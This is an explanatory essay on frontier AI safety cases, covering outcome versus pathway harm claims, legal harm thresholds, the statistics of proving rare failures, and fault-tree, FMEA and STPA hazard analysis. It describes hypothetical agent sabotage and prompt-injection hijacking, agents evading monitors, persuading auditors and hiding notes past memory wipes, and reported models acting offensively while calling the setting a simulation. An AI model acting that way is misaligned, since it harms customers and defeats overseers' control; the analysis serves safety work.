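# Mechanistic and outcome-based specifications of AI harm in safety cases

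## Safety cases and two ways to state a harm

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that people can safely put a system to a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft. Since 2024, researchers and developers have also written them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Typically the developer prepares the case before a major decision such as a release, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. They presume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

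*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts and sketches each for an imaginary model. The objective, or top claim, defines "safe enough". In the sketch, the model must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument breaks the top claim into smaller claims that together imply it. The sketch uses an inability argument, which holds that the model lacks certain dangerous abilities and so could not cause such an event even if it tried. The evidence consists of test results, reports from outside red-teamers (people who try to make the system misbehave) and expert advice on which abilities would be dangerous. The scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds. The sketch assumes that anyone with a free account can use the model and that an AI monitor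 flags suspected abuse to staff. It also allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and the developer needs a new case once the gains exceed that allowance.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which began using them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways adopted them after fatal accidents in the late 1980s, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Regulators were moving away from detailed rules and instead set goals, leaving operators to show how they met them. The record of safety cases is mixed. A review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft warned that safety cases had turned into paperwork, and critics point out that there is little hard evidence that the approach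 works.

Safety cases arrived quickly in AI. In March 2024, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out a framework for arguing that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. That year the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute) started a research programme on safety cases, and noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included versions of the idea in their plans for more capable models. Some safety engineers have objected. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that the AI work adopted the name but dropped much of the method. In older industries, engineers develop the case alongside the design and start from a list of hazards, whereas many AI cases are made at release, on the grounds that testing found nothing bad. The paper notes that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its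 development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the argument.

### A running example

Suppose a company ships software updates to millions of customers' machines, and an AI agent writes and submits some of the code. The harm in question is a loss above $1 billion from one incident. That figure comes from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), whose reviewers found that the case promised to rule out "severe harm" without defining it. They supplied their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, from a single incident. (Laws and company frameworks draw the line in various other places.)

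A loss of this size is realistic, and it can happen by accident and without AI. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. The same reviewers cite an estimate that this cost $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

With an agent in the company, at least three routes lead to a loss like that:

- **Sabotage.** The model pursues an aim its developer did not intend and deliberately hides harmful code in an update. Review misses it, the update ships, and the machines fail.
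- **Mistake.** The agent writes a bad line of code in good faith. Review misses it, and the rest follows as before.
- **Hijacking.** An outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a bug report. The agent follows them and submits harmful code, which again gets through.

The routes differ at the beginning and share an ending.

Feakins and colleagues use standard safety engineering terms from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is one that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In the example, the hazard is an agent that can change code on millions of machines, a hazardous event is a harmful change getting past review, and the harm outcome is the billion-dollar loss. A pathway is the chain of causes that runs from the AI system to the harm. The three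 bullets above are only outlines by the standard in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), where a well-formed pathway names the initiating hazard, the conditions it needs, the events in causal order, the barriers that may hold or fail, and the final harm.

"Threat model" is a looser term. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with what access. Touzet and colleagues say that threat modelling usually assumes an adversary who means to do harm, though they acknowledge that some sources use the term more broadly. Under the narrow definition, the mistake route would have no threat model, which would be odd given that a mistake caused the CrowdStrike outage. AI safety writers mostly use the broad sense, and Feakins and colleagues suggest that, for risks from the models themselves, a threat model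 is equivalent to a hazardous event in Guide 51.

### The outcome claim and the pathway claim

An outcome claim covers harm of a given kind and size, whatever its cause, while a pathway claim covers harm that comes about in a specified way. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, built a trial safety case that contains both, for a fictional robotics company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI coding agent to write product code. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, where unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty over the lifetime of the products. A lower-level claim sets a limit of 1 in 40,000 for harm through scheming, meaning the intentional and covert pursuit of an aim the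 company does not share. Barrett and colleagues concede that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 figure and log this as an open defeater (a reason that, if true, would break a step of the argument).

With the same numbers, the two forms look like this for the company that ships updates:

| | Outcome claim | Pathway claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Over the next three months, the chance that the agent causes a loss above $1 billion in one incident is below 1 in 10,000. | Over the next three months, the chance that the agent deliberately hides harmful code in an update, review misses it, the update ships, and a loss above $1 billion follows is below 1 in 40,000. |
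| What counts against it | Any such loss that the agent caused | Only a loss that came about by these steps |
| Where evidence can come from | The incident record, and defences that work against every route | Tests of single steps, such as whether reviewers catch planted code |
| What it leaves open | How the loss would happen | Every other route to the same loss |

The outcome claim is the stronger of the two at any given probability, because if the chance of the loss by all routes together is below 1 in 10,000, then so is the chance by sabotage alone, but not the reverse. It is also much harder to support directly. If the company relied on its record, n independent three-month periods without a billion-dollar loss would give a standard 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n on the chance per period. Getting that bound below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 periods without such a loss, or 7,500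 years, with an agent that never changes. So anyone who makes an outcome claim about a rare harm ends up reasoning about the pathways that could lead to it.

An outcome claim still has to tie the loss to the AI system, since the company could lose $1 billion on a day when the agent did nothing. Clymer and colleagues use a counterfactual test: AI systems cause a catastrophe if it happens and would have been unlikely to happen without their direct involvement. This test doesn't clearly settle some cases, such as when an engineer wrote the faulty line and the agent failed to flag it.

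Most published claims fall between the two forms. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) reports a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, would help bring about a later catastrophe. This names a kind of cause (misaligned action by the model) and a kind of outcome, but not the steps between them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its Claude Mythos Preview model is closer to the pathway form because it lists specific pathways under the general threat model.

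Clymer and colleagues split "won't cause a catastrophe" into claims such as "AI system weights won't leave the server", where weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. An escape of the weights is an intermediate step on a pathway to harm, and it happens before any loss has occurred. They list it under "unacceptable outcomes" but also call it a threat model, which shows how easily the terms are confused. Capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop, are even further from the harm. Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes, but they accept such thresholds as stand-ins in early cases and expect objectives to move towards direct measures of risk.

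Meta's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at length, explicitly joins the two forms. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, maps the causal pathways that could produce them, and counts a risk only if it meets several conditions, including that someone can identify a pathway to the outcome. This keeps the list of risks manageable and the scenarios testable, but it also excludes any harm that nobody can yet trace a pathway to, however large it might be.

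### Two meanings of "mechanistic"

People often call the pathway form "mechanistic" because it specifies how the harm comes about. In AI research, a mechanism can also mean a computation inside the model that produces a behaviour, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find such computations. A pathway is a chain of causes in the world, and someone can know the pathway without knowing the internal mechanism, or the reverse.

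Ordinary software failures show a complete pathway to harm that involves no AI model. In one case where every step is on record, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed erroneous code on August 1, 2012. The code sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

An AI system can leave a similar record of its actions while its inner workings stay obscure. In 2026 Anthropic analysed incidents in which its models, while trying to solve cybersecurity exercises, took offensive actions on the real internet. One of these models, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly described the setting as a simulation in its written reasoning. But the environment contained clear evidence that it was real, and the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model's reasoning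 acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm, but it continued the offensive actions. The transcripts record what the model did, but they do not establish what computation led to those actions.

A kind of argument that Clymer and colleagues call "eliciting latent knowledge" shows the reverse case most clearly. It assumes that an AI system internally represents whether its own actions are safe, and that developers could find and read this representation. Suppose this worked for the coding agent, and researchers found a pattern of activity that appears whenever the agent writes code it represents as harmful. They would have an internal mechanism, or part of one, but they still wouldn't know whether reviewers catch such code, how many machines an update reaches before someone stops it, or what the damage would cost.

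In practice, safety cases that name a mechanism have mostly described a pathway to harm. Touzet and colleagues quote a 2025 expert report that compares general-purpose models to growing brains or biological cells. According to the report, developers have only a "minimal ability" to explain why a model made one decision over another.

The two meanings are connected at one point in the running example. Sabotage and a mistake can produce the same line of bad code. They differ in whether the model was pursuing an unintended aim when it wrote the line, which is a fact about the model's internals. A company could therefore reconstruct every external step that led to the loss and still be unable to tell which of the two pathways caused it.

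### How the claims fit together

Let H be the harm, and let H₁ to Hₙ be the events in which the harm arrives by each of the n pathways that the safety case lists. Then

$$P(H) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(H_i) \;+\; P(H_{\text{unlisted}})$$

An outcome claim is about the left side, the probability that the harm happens by any route within the scope and period of the case. A pathway claim is about a term P(Hᵢ), the probability that the harm happens by pathway i. This requires every step of the pathway to be completed, so an attempt at sabotage that a reviewer catches adds nothing to P(Hᵢ). The last term is the probability that the harm happens by some route the case does not name.

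The sign is "at most" because pathways can overlap. An outsider's planted instruction might suit a model that was already inclined to sabotage, and the sum would then count one incident twice. Double counting overstates the risk, which doesn't undermine a safety claim, and the inequality holds whether or not the pathways are independent. Clymer and colleagues give the exact rule for two pathways, P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)][1 − P(B)], where P(A | not B) is the chance of A given that B does not happen. The correction is tiny for rare, independent events. If two independent pathways have chances of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 40,000, the chance of both occurring is 1 in 800 million.

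Barrett and colleagues avoid double counting by assigning every harm scenario to exactly one branch, with mixed cases going to the branch of the dominant cause. They admit that they have not tested this rule on hybrid cases. The rule lets them split RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 20,000 for harms that involve human malice, 1 in 40,000 for scheming and 1 in 40,000 for mistakes. The scheming branch then splits into harm through product code and harm through the company's own systems, but the product-code claim alone takes the full 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for the company's own systems. They describe the case as a draft and have yet to set the allocations at that level, but the same mistake is easy to make in any long argument of this kind.

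The last term, which covers the unlisted pathways, is the difficult one. Suppose the update company wants to support its outcome claim of 1 in 10,000, and shows that sabotage, mistake and hijacking each have a chance below 1 in 40,000. Those three bounds add up to three quarters of the limit. To support the claim, the company also needs evidence that all the unlisted pathways together have a chance below 1 in 40,000, and tests of the three listed ones provide little evidence of that. Some unlisted pathways are easy to think of. An employee might turn the agent against the company, which is neither sabotage by the model nor hijacking by an outsider. Reviewers might come to trust the agent so much that they stop checking its work closely.

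At the top level, RobotCorp's case divides harms by yes-or-no questions (human malice or none, scheming or mistake). In principle, this leaves no harm out, because every harm must fall on one side or the other, but someone still has to identify the harms within each branch. When Barrett and colleagues compared their case with British government guidance on human insiders, they found they had not considered an AI that exerts a malign influence on employees, or one that helps an outside attacker access the company's systems.

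## Harm thresholds in laws and company frameworks

Anyone who claims that an AI system is unlikely to cause serious harm must first decide how large a harm counts as serious. The State of California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to comply with it. New York's equivalent, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes most of its definitions from SB 53 almost word for word. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

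Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code covers the most advanced general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm", a term that Google DeepMind left undefined in its safety case on scheming.

### Results and causes in the definitions

The table separates the part of each definition that states a result from the part that adds a cause.

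| Text | Result | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| State of California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human; or evades its developer's or user's control |
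| New York State Senate, RAISE Act as amended | The same figures, but a fall in the value of shares does not count | The same list |
| European Commission, safety chapter | No figure | Four named risks (weapons of the same four kinds, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation), plus any others the developer identifies |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None in the definition |

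Only OpenAI's definition specifies harm by its result alone. The company then narrows it with five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track, the first of which is an identifiable causal pathway to the harm. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed these criteria. The two state laws include causes in the definition itself, so neither covers a billion-dollar loss unless the model was doing one of the things listed.

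Take the company from the running example, whose AI agent writes code for millions of machines, and suppose that a faulty update costs more than $1 billion. If the agent hid harmful code on purpose, it probably evaded its user's control, and the loss is of the kind the laws cover. If the agent made an honest mistake, the loss probably isn't. A bug is not a cyberattack, none of the four crimes fits, and the agent evaded nobody's control. Hijacking is harder to place. The agent did carry out something like a cyberattack, but a human reviewer looked at the code first, and it's unclear whether a review that missed the problem was "meaningful" oversight. (It is also unclear how much of the cost of an outage is "damage to, or loss of, property". Both laws include intangible property, but part of the cost is business that never takes place.)

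SB 53 separately lists "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the state within 15 days. Every item on this list also includes a cause. Two of the items require only a single death or injury, if it results from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to the model's weights. Another requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

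OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is at least 200 times the update company's loss. OpenAI explains that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address smaller harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules, uses different thresholds. The risks it covers include a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. It also says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A reader who sees OpenAI describe a risk as low therefore needs to know which definition it is using.

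The number of people in each law's harm threshold also changed during drafting. An earlier version of SB 53, analysed by the California State Assembly, set it at more than 100, and the RAISE Act as first passed set it at 100 or more. Both states later lowered it to more than 50 and left the $1 billion threshold unchanged.

The European chapter requires a developer to assess the four named risks and to search for others under five broad headings, such as public health and fundamental rights. The developer must then write scenarios for each risk and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros or a single word such as "moderate". To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer sorts its models into tiers. For the four named risks, it must define those tiers by what a model can do, and it may add risk estimates to the definition. The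 chapter therefore requires developers to estimate harm but lets them decide whether a risk is acceptable mostly on the basis of capabilities.

### The case for limiting the outcome

An outcome threshold with no list of causes covers causes that nobody foresaw. If California deleted its list, the law would also cover the honest mistake and an employee who turns the agent against the company. But a developer might then have to answer for any large accident in which one of its models played some part, and the legislature said in its findings that it wanted "targeted interventions". Writing the list, however, required lawmakers to predict the important causes in advance. The law provides for yearly advice on updating its definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, but not its definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the list.

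Outcome thresholds also let developers compare risks across domains. Tests of whether a model helps with virus work and whether it can break into a network have no common scale. If a developer estimated the deaths and financial losses each risk could cause, it could see which one needed additional safety researchers more.

The comparison is limited because a definition that uses both casualties and dollars implies an exchange rate between them. SB 53 treats 50 casualties and $1 billion as equally catastrophic, which comes to $20 million per person. OpenAI's figures (thousands of people, hundreds of billions of dollars) suggest a rate closer to $100 million. Probably nobody chose these rates deliberately, but a developer that ranks a cyber risk against a biological one will use some rate, intentionally or not.

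The third argument is that an outcome threshold lets the developer choose the method. SB 53 doesn't prescribe thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but requires large developers to define and assess their own. This resembles the goal-setting approach of British safety regulators. The approach suits a technology that changes quickly, since a rule requiring a particular kind of filter could be out of date within a year. The drawback is that a developer can choose a lenient method.

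### Adding a limit on likelihood

None of the four texts sets a maximum probability. The state laws cover any "foreseeable and material" risk, OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risks it tracks, and the European chapter requires an estimate but sets no maximum. A safety case needs a maximum probability, or at least a standard for acceptable risk, because without one nobody can tell whether the evidence is good enough.

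*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that developers and regulators set risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm together. In its template, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Other industries already use numerical limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

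One of the main reasons Koessler and colleagues give for fixing risk limits in advance is that a company then has less room to justify accepting whatever risk its newest model poses. They also expect such limits to help ensure that companies act on their risk estimates. However, they point out that AI risk estimates are highly unreliable, that a hard limit creates an incentive to produce low estimates, and that setting a limit requires difficult value judgements about how to weigh harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to make those judgements.

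They recommend a compromise in which a developer chooses a risk threshold, models the pathways to harm to identify which capabilities would push the risk above it, and then bases its decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. If risk estimates improve, the risk threshold should guide decisions more directly. This seems sensible, but the developer still has to rely on an unreliable risk estimate to set the capability threshold, and an error in that estimate carries over to every model later tested against the threshold.

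The template also specifies more than an outcome. It names an actor (cybercriminals), and it limits an increase in likelihood, which requires a comparison with a world where the system isn't available. Koessler and colleagues say that whoever sets a threshold must first decide which risk scenarios it covers, which means choosing some of the causes before setting the number.

### Why a clean record proves so little

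The most direct way to support an outcome claim would be to run the system many times and count the disasters. Suppose a tester runs n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p of failure, and sees no failures. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

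The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. One failure raises the bound to roughly 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4.7 million trials to support the same one-in-a-million claim.

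Applied to limits that people have actually proposed, the rule gives these figures:

| Limit | Clean record needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million per plant-year ("broadly acceptable" in UK nuclear regulation) | 3 million plant-years |
| 1 in 10 million per year (the imaginary model in Buhl and colleagues' sketch) | 30 million years |
| 1 in a billion per flight-hour (US aviation) | 3 billion flight-hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft |

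An AI agent gets through far more trials than an aircraft does, but counting each task as a trial doesn't shorten the testing, because the allowed failure rate per trial falls by the same factor as the number of trials rises. Suppose the update company's agent completes a million coding tasks every three months. To keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 per three months, the failure rate per task has to be below 1 in 10 billion, and showing that takes 30 billion tasks without a failure. At a million tasks per quarter, that is 30,000 quarters, the same as when each quarter counted as one trial. Running the tasks in simulation would be faster, but a simulation can't show how much a faulty update would harm customers, so the company would be testing some earlier step and inferring the rest.

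Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that ordinary statistical testing would take impractically long to confirm that aircraft software meets the failure rates aviation requires. Hardware engineers can avoid this problem by measuring the failure rates of individual parts and combining them, since parts that wear out separately fail more or less independently. But a design flaw in software is present in every copy from the start, so the copies can't be assumed to fail independently.

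Butler and Finelli also considered the most promising solution, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote on the output. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs and do so independently, both fail together once in 10 billion, and 300,000 trials per version without a failure would be enough to bound each rate. But experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Confirming that two versions fail independently at such low rates takes about as much testing as the original problem requires. A company that tests its coding agent and its code reviewers separately and multiplies the two failure rates faces the same difficulty.

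Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a person should believe about the future after seeing a clean record. In a simple version of the calculation, the person starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next n will also be clean is

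$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

After ten years without a disaster, the odds of another ten without one are about even. Much greater confidence requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how engineers built the system or the history of similar ones. Littlewood and Strigini examined these kinds of evidence and thought that combining them helps, but not enough to support the most demanding claims.

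These results assume that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same, which are generous assumptions for AI. Attackers choose their inputs instead of drawing them at random, and developers update their models every few months. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, which is why the European Commission's chapter requires developers to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get out of it. This is prudent, but it means that a good result on such a test is weak evidence of safety.

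Near misses are more common than disasters, so they are easier to count. The European chapter requires developers to consider near misses when identifying risks, and the deception item on California's list of reportable incidents serves much the same purpose. But to estimate the probability of a billion-dollar loss from a count of near misses, a developer also needs a claim about the later steps of the pathway, namely how often a near miss turns into such a loss.

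### Attribution and added risk

The current texts tie a loss to the AI system in two ways.

Under both state laws, the test is whether the developer's activities with the model will "materially contribute" to the harm, but neither law defines the phrase. The model clearly need not be the only cause, but a trivial role isn't enough, and the exclusions give some guidance on how much contribution is required. Harm from information that a model provides doesn't count if the same information is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form. To apply that exclusion, an investigator has to know what information the model gave the attacker and where else the attacker could have found it, neither of which can be determined from the size of the loss.

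New York lawmakers changed their test for attributing harm to a developer when a human's actions link the model to the harm. In an early print of the bill, the New York State Senate attributed such harm to the developer if its activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the human to cause it. The version that the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set a stricter test with three conditions: the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the human's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and a different design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. In the hijacking case, all three conditions depend on how the attack worked and what would have stopped it. The amended act replaced this test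 with "materially contribute", but kept a clause that lets a developer argue that some other person or factor was responsible.

OpenAI uses a different comparison when it decides which capabilities to track. A risk must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the outcome as described, at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, with the tools available around 2021 and no frontier AI. This test can classify the same incident differently from "materially contribute". An ordinary faulty update caused the CrowdStrike outage, so an equally bad update from an AI agent is arguably not a net new outcome, even if the agent wrote every line of it. If the agent allowed a novice to cause the same outage for a few hundred dollars, the outcome would be net new. Whether an outcome is net new therefore depends on how much of the pathway its description includes.

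The choice of baseline also makes a large difference. Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each model raises the chance of some attack by 10% over what was possible just before. Each developer can truthfully report a small increase, even though the chance has risen by 61% in total. A fixed baseline such as 2021 avoids this, because the fifth developer has to count the whole 61%. California's exclusion for public information has a similar effect. It applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's.

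Added risk is even harder to measure than risk itself. Suppose that 1 software company in 1,000 loses $1 billion to a bad update each year without AI agents, and 1.1 in 1,000 do with them. The added risk is 1 in 10,000 per year. A researcher would need records from about 1.6 million company-years with agents, and the same number without, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. By the rule of three, 30,000 company-years without a loss are enough to put an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on a risk. The comparison would not require knowing how agents cause losses, just as a drug trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why. But nobody will ever have that many records, so the developer has to reason about the steps by which the agent could add to the risk.

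The two tests can give opposite results. If a careful agent replaces careless programmers, the company may suffer fewer disastrous updates, in which case the agent's added risk is negative. But the agent will still have materially contributed to almost every disaster that does occur.

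## From an outcome to a list of pathways

Nobody can collect a long enough record to support a claim about a rare harm directly, so a developer has to work out which pathways could lead to that harm. Safety engineers have several methods for this. Fault tree analysis works backwards from the harm, failure mode analysis works forwards from the parts of the system, and STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) examines who controls what. For the company whose AI agent writes updates for millions of machines, the three methods identify noticeably different routes to a $1 billion loss.

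### Fault trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s to study how a Minuteman missile might launch by accident. The analyst writes the harm at the top, asks what would directly cause it, and repeats the question for each cause until the events are simple enough to estimate. The analyst joins the causes with AND gates, which require every event beneath them to happen, or OR gates, which require only one.

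```
Loss above $1 billion in one incident
└─ AND
   ├─ Harmful code enters an update
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ The agent hides it on purpose (sabotage)
   │     ├─ The agent writes it in error (mistake)
   │     └─ The agent follows planted instructions (hijacking)
   ├─ Review misses it
   ├─ The update reaches millions of machines before anyone stops it
   └─ Customers can't restore their machines quickly
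```

Engineers call a combination of events a minimal cut set if it is enough to cause the harm and every event in it is needed. This tree has three minimal cut sets, each with four events. If the company let the agent ship urgent fixes without review, some of them would shrink to three events, and this would be obvious from the tree.

The gates also have simple arithmetic. The probability at an OR gate is at most the sum of the probabilities below it. At an AND gate with two events, it is

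$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

The condition in the last term can greatly change the estimate. Suppose reviewers miss 1 in 100 of the agent's honest mistakes but half of the faults it hides on purpose. An analyst who measured review on honest mistakes and used that miss rate for every route would understate the risk of sabotage by a factor of 50.

The main weakness is that a fault tree contains only the causes the analyst thought of. This one omits an employee who turns the agent against the company, and nothing in the diagram shows the gap (experiments suggest that people rarely notice missing branches). Fault trees also handle slow changes badly. This one shows "Review misses it" as a single event, though the cause might be that reviewers came to trust the agent over a year and stopped reading its code.

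### Failure mode analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis runs in the other direction. Engineers list the components, write down how each could fail, and trace the effect of each failure forwards. They often score every entry from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. A few rows for the update company might look like this:

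| Component | How it fails | Effect | How the company would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Writes a line that crashes machines at start-up | Machines fail if the update ships | Automated tests or review |
| Test suite | Skips configuration files | A faulty configuration ships | Customer complaints |
| Release server | Sends an update to every machine at once | No early warning from a small group | The server's log, afterwards |
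| Undo tool | Runs only on a machine that can start | Crashed machines stay down | A practice drill |

The fault tree had a branch for customers who can't restore their machines, but an analyst could easily have stopped there without asking why, and so missed the undo tool. Failure mode analysis also doesn't require anyone to name the disaster in advance, so it can reveal harms that weren't on the original list, such as an agent copying customer data into its logs.

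Because the table covers failures one at a time, it tends to miss combinations of them. It also handles sabotage poorly. An engineer could enter "the agent hides harmful code" as a failure mode, but a model with an unintended aim might wait until the best reviewer is away rather than fail at some average rate, as a worn part does. The table also has no obvious row for an accident in which every component did what its designers intended.

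### STPA

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed STPA with such accidents in mind. It has four stages:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard in STPA is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, for example "a harmful update is live on machines that nobody can restore remotely". (In ISO/IEC Guide 51, the hazard would be the agent that can change the code.)
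2. They draw a map of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The controllers can be people, teams, ordinary programs or AI agents.
3. For each instruction, or "control action", they ask whether it could be unsafe if a controller fails to give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time.
4. They work out why each unsafe control action might happen. The reasons can include software bugs, missing information, false beliefs and conflicting goals.

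One control action at the update company is the release manager's order to halt a rollout. The manager might never give it, might give it halfway through a two-part update and leave machines with mismatched parts, might give it after most machines have the update, or might lift it before engineers have found the fault. In stage four, the analyst looks for reasons the manager might be late. One plausible reason is that the dashboard counts error reports from customers' machines, and a crashed machine can't send any. The dashboard, the machines' reporting software and the manager could all be working as intended while the outage spreads. An analyst could have found this with either of the other methods, but only STPA includes a question that leads directly to it.

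Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a scenario from a safety case that Korbak and colleagues sketched the same year. An AI company uses an agent it doesn't fully trust to run research experiments, and the agent might send secret code outside the company. The safeguards include a weaker but trusted model that watches the agent, a human auditor, a memory wipe between tasks, and the option of shutting the whole deployment down. Mylius listed six losses, took hazards from an existing threat model, and followed one loss and one hazard through to the end. The four loss scenarios worked out in detail were:

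- Staff detect an attempt to steal code but delay the shutdown because of pressure to finish research, and the security team lacks the authority to insist.
- A bug stops the memory wipe from working, and nobody checks that it worked.
- The agent persuades the human auditor that a suspicious piece of work is fine.
- The agent makes small changes to ordinary files, which serve as notes to itself that survive the memory wipe.

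Of these, only the memory bug would be an obvious entry in a table of component failures. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. That seems likely, but the study is a demonstration and doesn't compare STPA with an unstructured analysis of the same system. Korbak and colleagues didn't mean their sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. A Google pilot that Mylius cites provides better evidence. Two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying STPA to the reliability of an ordinary service. They found defects, and catching these at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

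STPA produces no probabilities, so it can't by itself support a limit such as 1 in 10,000. It also produces a lot of documentation. Mylius's control actions are numbered up to at least 24, and asking four questions about each gives nearly 100 entries before any analysis of causes. The analysis still depends on somebody choosing the losses and hazards at the start.

According to Mylius, AI developers' safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts, but none describes a systematic method for identifying hazards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks and gave most close to zero for commitments to find previously unknown risks.

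### Capability as the hazard

Work on AI pathways often treats the model's capability as the hazard, though none of these methods requires this. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, modelled six risks this way where applicable: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Chin divides each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons, the hazard is a model able to help make them, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin calls the capability a hazard because the same knowledge of biology can serve medicine or an attack, but admits that the line between a hazard and other sources of risk is partly subjective.

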